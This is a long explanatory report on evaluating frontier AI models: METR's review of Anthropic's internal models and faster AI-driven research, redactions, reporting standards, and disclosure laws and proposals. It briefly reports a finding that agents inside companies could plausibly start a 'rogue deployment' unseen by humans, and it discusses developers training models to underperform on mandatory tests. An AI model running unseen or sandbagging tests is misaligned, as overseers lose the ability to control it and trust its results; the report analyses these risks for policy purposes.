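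METR's list of what it saw, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes measurements from several stages of training and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, highlights another item, the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees. No public record of release delays includes these dates. With them, METR could place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold.

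METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, although Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected.

For the autumn review, METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews. It did not run the unreleased models, and had not asked to, so their scores were in effect self-reported. If Anthropic had tested its newer models with a better harness than its older ones, METR would have had to notice this in the records. METR had run unreleased models earlier in the year for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes that project, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The project found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human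 knowledge.

### How much faster the models are improving

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic adopted Epoch AI's method but added benchmarks, most of them internal, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with those Epoch AI publishes.

METR found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

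Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumptions behind the scale. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. That range would mean the last year brought between about 13 months and nearly three years of progress at the old rate.

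An invented example shows why such an assumption can matter so much. Suppose the best model's score on an old benchmark rises from 27% to 73% in one year, and the best score on a new benchmark rises from 13% to 87% in the next. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1 in the index's equation, capability rose by 2.0 units in the first year and 3.8 in the second, so progress became 1.9 times as fast. But if the new benchmark's tasks are more alike in difficulty, giving it a steeper slope of 1.7, the same scores convert to a rise of only 2.2 units in the second year, and progress barely sped up.

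The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores overstate their abilities and the pooled trend is a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. If recent growth were the same in both calculations, earlier growth across all developers would have been about 36% faster than Anthropic's (1.9/1.4). Anthropic could test the first explanation by rerunning its older models with its current harness, but outsiders can't do this for any model that Anthropic has withdrawn.

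The internal models did help with one question that public scores had left open, which was whether the pace of progress had increased lastingly or capabilities had jumped once. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with no change in pace before or after. One unusually strong model is consistent with both explanations. Later models can distinguish them, because they should stay a fixed distance above the old trend after a single jump but move further above it after a lasting increase in pace. The newer unreleased models made a lasting increase look more likely, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

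METR based its overall judgement on the index and other evidence, some of which Anthropic later redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

"Well-specified" restricts the finding to tasks with clear instructions and answers that can be graded. This limit was easy to miss in the news coverage. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, says in its summary line that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". A model that gets better at gradable tasks may improve more slowly at deciding which experiment to try next, and neither the AECI nor any public benchmark measures that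 skill well.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR also had to judge what had caused the acceleration, since a company can improve its models faster by buying more chips, hiring more researchers or having good ideas. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

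The staff who spoke to METR disagreed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more with AI help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji reactions on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was a speedup of about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the answer was accurate, overall progress might only double. For example, half the time in a research project might go to people's work and half to waiting for training runs. If AI makes the people 12 times faster but doesn't shorten the waiting, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its original time, which is a speedup of about 1.8 times.

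Before METR's review, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called the evidence for acceleration from Mythos "extremely limited" and doubted that Anthropic's staff survey corresponded to any particular measure of benefit. If Anthropic was relying on a more detailed analysis, Redwood Research wanted the company to publish it or let third parties review it privately. METR later made a serious attempt at such a private review.

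If progress became twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7. A pace that rose from one unit to two would have reached only 1.2 units without the additional AI help, and 2/1.2 is about 1.7. This calculation leaves out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025, so AI's total effect could be larger.

### What Anthropic redacted

The terms of the review let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR was able to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

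METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Readers can check some of METR's main conclusions much more fully than others.

| Conclusion | What readers can see | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | The AECI estimates, the confidence interval and the range under other assumptions | The redacted evidence that METR weighed alongside the index |
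| AI accounts for most of the acceleration | The estimate of about 80%, the staff polls and some remarks from interviews | Part of the evidence METR used to choose between explanations |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters most for forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the details. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with each faster round of research speeding up the next. Whether it compounds depends on the bottlenecks. A shortage of chips or good ideas could hold progress at twice the old rate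 for years, and readers cannot see why METR thought this unlikely.

The full report would not necessarily settle such questions. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Some people have taken the redactions as a sign that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger, and Mowshowitz reads METR as implying this. It may be true, since METR's conclusion is slightly above the 1.9 from the main AECI analysis, but such a small difference is weak evidence of how strong the hidden case is.

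### Two versions of the August Risk Report

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the dangers its models pose. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and Brinsa compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

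METR used numbers from the private version to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it made an uncertain estimate close to a boundary sound like a definite result on one side of it. METR could move the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing an assumption, so a gap of 0.03 is trivial. Commercial secrecy hardly explains the omission of "plausibly more than two", which would have revealed no research method. Brinsa was able to quote the private wording by November, so Anthropic apparently did not object to its becoming public then.

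The factor of two mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Cotra gives two conditions for what the policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI":

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its R&D.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that R&D, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

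METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main assessment. METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

These two judgements are compatible. An early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, and a company can be improving its models twice as fast while they are still unable to cause a catastrophe. But the public wording in August gave readers the impression that the warning had not yet been triggered, when Anthropic thought it might have been.

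Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the unredacted assessment, went further and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading, but the published numbers don't establish it. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate of the earlier period, while METR's factor of 1.9 is relative to the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so a comparison with its best earlier rate could give a lower figure. But the condition applies even if Anthropic only expects a doubling, and METR saw no obvious reason for the acceleration to stop. In the filing for its sale of shares, which Cotra also quotes, Anthropic made the slightly weaker claim that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

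The delay in publication limited the review's usefulness as a warning. METR published its view of the July models 113 days after the date it covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, those 113 days brought as much progress as about seven and a half months at the old rate.

### An earlier review with better public evidence

METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate.

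Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic had asked its staff about the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also criticised Anthropic for considering only full automation of R&D, since AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it fully. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

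METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the February report alone. It agreed because, since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had suggested that the model could not do the R&D in question, and there had been no public reports of anyone using it to automate a key field.

Customers had tried Opus 4.6 on their own problems for months, and METR could learn something even from their failures. For an unreleased model, a reviewer has only the company's scores and its staff's impressions, with no independent evidence to check them against, so a mistake like the one in the survey is harder to catch.

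### Arguments over the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended them on similar grounds but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

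This is a better argument than ordinary commercial secrecy. An analysis of what limits Anthropic's research would show a rival where to spend its money. If the rival then sped up too, a report about the dangers of fast AI progress would have added to them. The argument is weaker for evidence that shows only how much Anthropic has sped up, not how. Outsiders don't know exactly what Anthropic removed, so they can't tell how much of it was evidence of that kind.

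Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could provide neither the unredacted report nor the omitted information, and called the difficulty of verifying METR's work "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

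Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but said Anthropic could still share it with a parliamentary committee in confidence. In his view, Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

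Byrne is right that an argument against publication does not by itself justify refusing a confidential copy. Anthropic could reply that a committee of politicians might leak it, and that MPs are unlikely to understand material that confused specialists. A technical body would find the material easier to understand. White's letter mentions Anthropic's existing work with the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff could read the full assessment and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence.

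Mowshowitz also wanted fewer redactions but would accept them if that was the only way to have the report. He suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. Companies invite reviewers in voluntarily, and frequent subpoenas could discourage them from doing so. But if a company can keep the decisive evidence from everyone except a reviewer it has chosen, the public has to trust that reviewer's reputation. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

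METR took no money for the review and openly criticised the wording of Anthropic's report, which are good reasons to trust it. But it depends on AI companies for access, and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic among its past partners, so it has some reason to avoid offending them. It isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred, since a finding of rapid progress could both alarm regulators and attract investors.

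### What private access can't provide

METR's review provided information that public benchmarks did not about the models Anthropic's staff were using. Benchmarks also can't show why progress has sped up, whereas METR could at least compare explanations with internal records and ask researchers about them. This is more useful for estimating how soon AI will take over AI research than another score for a public model.

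The review did not let outsiders compare Anthropic's internal models with those of other companies. The AECI is Anthropic's own index, and METR has published no equivalent assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind from the same months. A reader who learns that Anthropic's progress has doubled therefore can't tell whether Anthropic is pulling ahead or every company has sped up. Other researchers also could not repeat the work, whereas Epoch AI was able to rerun GPQA Diamond and check the scores that companies had announced.

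METR could supply some of the missing benchmark data itself by running its time-horizon tasks on the internal models and publishing the results, as it does for public models. It would control the harness, so the scores would no longer come from Anthropic, and it could give the same tasks to every company's models. Rivals could learn from a time horizon in hours how far ahead a company was, but not how it gained that lead.

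## Reporting standards and disclosure laws

Anthropic decided what METR could publish about its internal models, but other approaches give companies less control over what is disclosed. Researchers have written reporting standards that list the details a reader needs to judge a test, and governments have begun to require some disclosure by law. However, the standards are voluntary, and none of the laws requires every company to run a particular benchmark.

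### How STREAM grades a system card

The most detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers tests of chemical and biological risk, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | An example of what a system card should state |
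|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What score would show that the model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there were and who wrote the answer key |
| Elicitation (how testers got the model's best performance) | 3 | Whether the tested version was the one the company released |
| Model performance | 3 | The margin of error and the number of runs |
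| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What results would have changed the company's conclusion |

A grader gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. Under the criterion on uncertainty, a card that reports only an average score of 47.3% gets nothing. Adding a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5% earns half a point, and also stating that the average comes from ten runs earns the full point. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies. Without this strict rule, a card could get a high total score even if it didn't state which version of the model the company had tested.

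The standard also lets a company leave out a dangerous detail without losing credit if the company shares it with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the card.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a company could get full marks for a badly designed test or for one that no other company has run. It is mainly useful for supplying test settings that reports would otherwise omit, and it does not make scores comparable or independent.

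### One virology test in three system cards

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, later applied it to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The companies had published all three cards in spring and early summer 2025, before the standard existed. The paper used 23 criteria, counting alternatives, such as the separate sets for human and automated graders, only once.

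Together, the cards at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight. No card met nearly as many for any single test. OpenAI's card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but only eight of 22 for a set of long biology questions. The best result for Anthropic's card was 11 of 23, and for Google's it was five of 19.

All three cards reported some form of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment.

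| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the test | Choose the one correct answer | Choose all the correct answers | Choose the one correct answer |
| Labelled confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' scores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Example question | No | No | No |

OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the easier form of the test, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on the harder form, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. The easier form may no longer have been able to distinguish the models. SecureBio published its recommended method after o3's system card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it, and OpenAI did state which form it had used. The score it reported was probably accurate, but it did not show o3's improvement in a potentially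 dangerous skill.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. However, the virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took the harder version of the test.

No card met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues singled out three of these omissions:

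- an example question from each test
- a full account of how the testers had prompted and equipped the model
- the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion about risk

Anthropic's card, for instance, included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example question, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. A company can black out the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 publication. Releasing one question would also cause much less contamination than releasing the whole test.

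The grading required judgement. Two of the researchers independently graded most of the tests, but only one made the first assessment of Gemini's card, and all three applied a standard they had helped to write. They sent their findings to the companies before settling the grades. The large gap between Google and the others is probably real, but a difference of one or two criteria may not be.

Nobody seems to have published a STREAM grading of a later card. Reed and colleagues had the impression that cards were becoming more detailed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight developers using different criteria. It reported that Anthropic had run its final safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a detail that STREAM covers, but had not tested for chemical risk. This is too little evidence to establish a trend.

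### What EvalCards could not find

Ordinary benchmark scores often lack the same kinds of detail. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on the subject and proposes a short form that developers could publish with a model. The form has space for each score's benchmark, metric and prompt type, as well as the languages tested, safety results and outside risk assessments. The team tried to fill it in for three models using only public documents.

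OLMo 2, an open model with unusually full documentation, was still time-consuming to review. The team reviewing it often had to look up a benchmark's original paper to learn how the score was calculated. The documentation reported safety as a single average of 80.6 across six datasets, which could have hidden a serious weakness on one of them. The team found no outside risk assessment of the model.

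In its announcement, Alibaba said that it had trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 119 languages but did not say which of them it had tested. The team worked out a list of 63 from the benchmarks Alibaba cited. It found no safety results. This would be less surprising for a base model than for a tuned one, but the form also lists scores for following instructions and using tools, skills that usually come from tuning. Some of the scores may therefore belong to the tuned version, a mistake that clearer documentation would have prevented.

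For Gemini Flash 2.0, the team found 13 benchmark scores but could not determine the metric or prompt type for any of them. Google's announcement described a review by its Responsibility and Safety Committee but did not give the findings or name the tests.

Three models are too few to represent the industry, and Dhar and colleagues have not yet tested whether the form helps readers. Even a completed form would only explain a score. Readers could compare two models only if both developers had chosen the same benchmark and similar settings.

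### The fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best measure of the trend in voluntary disclosure is an index that researchers from Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It scores each company out of 100, with one point for each listed item the company discloses about its main model, from training data to usage policies. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

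The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Mistral's score fell by 37 points in a year, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2.

Companies changed less than the fall in the average suggests. Of the 100 items in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers made several others stricter. The list of companies also changed. But there are signs of a real decline. Half as many companies sent in reports as in 2024, and some withheld information they had once published. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

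Twelve of the 13 companies published capability scores when they released their models, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, and only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat a risk test.

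IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but OpenAI and Anthropic might lose more by doing so. IBM put the total cost of its Granite model at $10 million, so a rival would gain much less from learning IBM's methods than from learning those behind a leading model. But this risk is a poor reason to withhold the prompts used in a public benchmark.

### California's SB 53

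One argument for disclosure laws is that developers can withdraw voluntary disclosure. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill that was stronger than its successor, SB 53. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, takes what the California State Assembly's analysis calls a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest such law in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

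The California law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't name any test. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, companies must also publish reports that summarise a model's capabilities, the results of risk assessments and any third-party evaluations. These reports are due when a company releases a new frontier model or substantially changes one.

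"Catastrophic risk" roughly means a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law therefore doesn't require scores for mathematics or programming, and a company could describe the result of a biological test in words.

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lets a company redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Anthropic's redactions to METR's review show how much a company can remove under a broad exception.

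The law covers models that companies use internally, but the public doesn't see the risk assessments. A company also doesn't have to publish a report on a model it never releases. Its framework must address the risks of using models internally, and it must regularly send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An analysis on the California Legislature's website records that lawmakers removed an earlier requirement to publish these assessments. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the office limits access to the summaries to staff who need them.

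Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's main duties. No penalty seems to have become public in the law's first 11 months.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, but companies don't have to comply until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

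The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical frameworks and public reports. New York therefore doesn't name any tests either, and a company's framework must cover internal use. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a company can meet the reporting duty with its system card and can redact sensitive information.

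New York will be stricter than California about incidents and repeated violations. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The tracking site BillTrack50 lists New York's penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The more important difference may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. Its rules might ask for details that STREAM also covers, such as the model version and the number of runs. That would make the public reports more useful without a new law, but it would depend on how broadly the office interprets its authority.

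Federal action could still weaken both laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, though the federal government can challenge such a law in court. New York's act also lets its new office accept federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, according to Davis Polk.

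### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring testing. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The article doesn't name a benchmark or set a passing score.

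A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project from EvalCards, dates the code's chapters on transparency and on safety and security to 10 July 2025 in its references. Companies that sign the safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including its evaluations. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

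Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on the transparency index than those that hadn't. But most of the difference came from matters such as usage policies, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

The Act mainly covers models on the European market. One of its recitals, which guide how courts read the law, excludes a model used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The text does not settle whether a model used only for a company's own research is exempt. The company could argue that it is, but a regulator could answer that the research is essential to the company's next product.

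The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even for the smallest company subject to the main duties of California's SB 53, that is roughly 15 times the state's maximum for one violation. No such fine seems to have become public by December.

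### Bills before the US Congress

Three federal proposals would give the US government a larger role in testing AI models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December, and none would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how strictly they would regulate AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits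 on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A single federal body could test every company's models the same way, which neither state law requires. Outsiders would benefit only if that body also published the scores.

### Why a report to a regulator isn't a comparable score

Suppose two companies release models and both comply fully with SB 53. One reports that its model stayed below the company's danger threshold on a private test of 33 questions. The other reports a score of 59% on the easier form of the virology test. Readers can't tell which model knows more about dangerous biology. An official with both unredacted reports couldn't tell either, because the companies ran different tests. Publishing more of each report would help readers judge the individual results but wouldn't make them comparable.

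Confidential reporting still has advantages. A regulator can read the dangerous questions and answers that a company should not publish, and can demand more tests or impose a fine without revealing that material. Companies may also be more candid in private, as Anthropic was in the private version of its August Risk Report. If California had required companies to publish every assessment of internal models, some might have been shorter and vaguer.

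Anthropic's report also shows a drawback of relying on private disclosure, since its public wording was misleading. The independent statements that STREAM recommends are a useful compromise for details that really are dangerous. The public can learn from them that a test was sound, but not how one company's model compares with another's.

Requiring every company to run the same test would have its own problems, because tests go out of date faster than laws change. If a law had named the easier form of the virology test in early 2025, the official scores would have shown no progress between o1 and o3.

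Companies want high scores on most benchmarks, but they would want a low score on a mandatory test that could delay a release or require expensive safeguards. A company could get a low score by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities, or by training the model to do badly on that kind of question. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated the official emissions tests of its diesel cars. A low score could also make people overlook dangers that the test didn't cover.

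These objections are strongest against a law that names a particular test and lets companies run it themselves. They are weaker if a regulator can choose and replace the tests, keep the questions secret, run them on every company's models, and publish the overall scores with the model version and harness used. The EU's AI Office can already evaluate models itself in some circumstances, though it has no general duty to publish its findings. A regulator that runs the tests would need staff who know how to get the best performance from a model, and a version of each model without safeguard classifiers, to avoid the problem testers had with Fable 5.

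## Rules and access for independent evaluators

Disclosure laws don't give the public comparable scores, mainly because companies still choose and run most of the tests. Several proposals would give part of that work to outsiders. Some concern ordinary benchmarks, and others concern evaluators who work inside the companies.

### Secret questions with a public design

Truong and colleagues would keep a benchmark's content secret and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking answers and the method of combining the marks into a score. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it.

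Contamination is one reason for the secrecy. In one test, GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Another reason comes from economic theory about people who adapt their behaviour to a scoring rule. If developers know that programming counts for 80% of the score on a benchmark that combines programming and chemistry, they will put most of their effort into programming. If they know only that one of the two subjects will count for 80%, a cautious developer will work on both.

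The paper compares five existing tests.

| Test | Questions | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, the American college entrance exam | Secret | Public, with studies of how well scores predict college grades |
| NIST's face-recognition test | Secret, often even after the test | Published procedures, but little detail about the tasks |
| Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards | Secret | Only broad task categories are public |
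| Chatbot Arena | New ones from visitors | Public ranking method |
| Stanford's HELM | Public | Public, with full documentation |

The SAT and the NIST test come closest to the recommendation. SAT questions are easier to keep secret than questions for a hosted AI model, because a student can't memorise a whole exam and pass it on, whereas a tester has to send every question to the company hosting the model.

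Keeping all the test content secret would go too far, because that content includes the marking rule. For example, readers could interpret Claude Fable 5's scores on GPQA Diamond only if they knew whether refusals counted as failures. Elsewhere in the paper, Truong and colleagues list scoring criteria among the things to publish, so they may not intend to keep the marking rule secret. A tester could also hide the scoring weights during a test and publish them afterwards, which would preserve most of the benefit of secrecy.

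Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, raise a different objection to private test sets. They warn that the companies that write them have financial incentives and conflicts of interest, and may introduce bias even when acting in good faith. For example, a company that sells training data to developers could write test questions that resemble the data it has sold, which would favour its customers. Publishing the test's design might not reveal this, so the company would also need to publish its customer list.

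### Auditors for launch scores

Another proposal would have outside auditors run every benchmark that a developer reports at launch. The developer would submit its model at least a week before release. The auditor would run each benchmark in a standard harness and, if the developer wanted, in the developer's own harness, then publish all the scores on launch day.

The history of SWE-bench Verified shows why this would help. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off, then turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6. OpenAI used 477 problems from o3-mini onwards, and Google seems to have used the full set for Gemini 3.

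The missing problems alone can change a model's score. A model that solves 382 of 477 problems scores 80%, but on all 500 it would score between 76% and 81%, depending on how it did on the other 23. The number of runs matters less. Anthropic averaged five runs for Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6, which makes the later score more precise but doesn't bias it up or down.

Under the proposal, the company could still report selectively, because it would tell the auditor which tests to run. To prevent this, the auditor would have to choose at least a core set of tests. A week is also short for long agent tasks, since METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation.

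Developers have little reason to give up control of their own scores, and car makers once felt the same way. Euro NCAP has published independent crash-test ratings since 1997. Manufacturers first complained that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. Governments and large businesses could create a similar incentive by refusing to sign big contracts for models without audited scores, though this would not affect models that a company never launches.

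### AEF-1 and the open letter

To assess internal models, evaluators need access that only the company can give, so the terms of that access matter more. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for those terms, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and publication. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce's *Governance* page dates AEF-1 to 4 December 2025 and describes it as a standard with a checklist.

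An evaluator answers the checklist's questions about its relationship with the company and publishes the answers with its findings. METR did this for its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. A completed checklist helps readers decide how far to trust an evaluator, but it doesn't make different evaluators' results comparable.

In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter about embedded evaluators. More than 100 people had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) when it came out, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis. The number later passed 200. The letter has five conditions:

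- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
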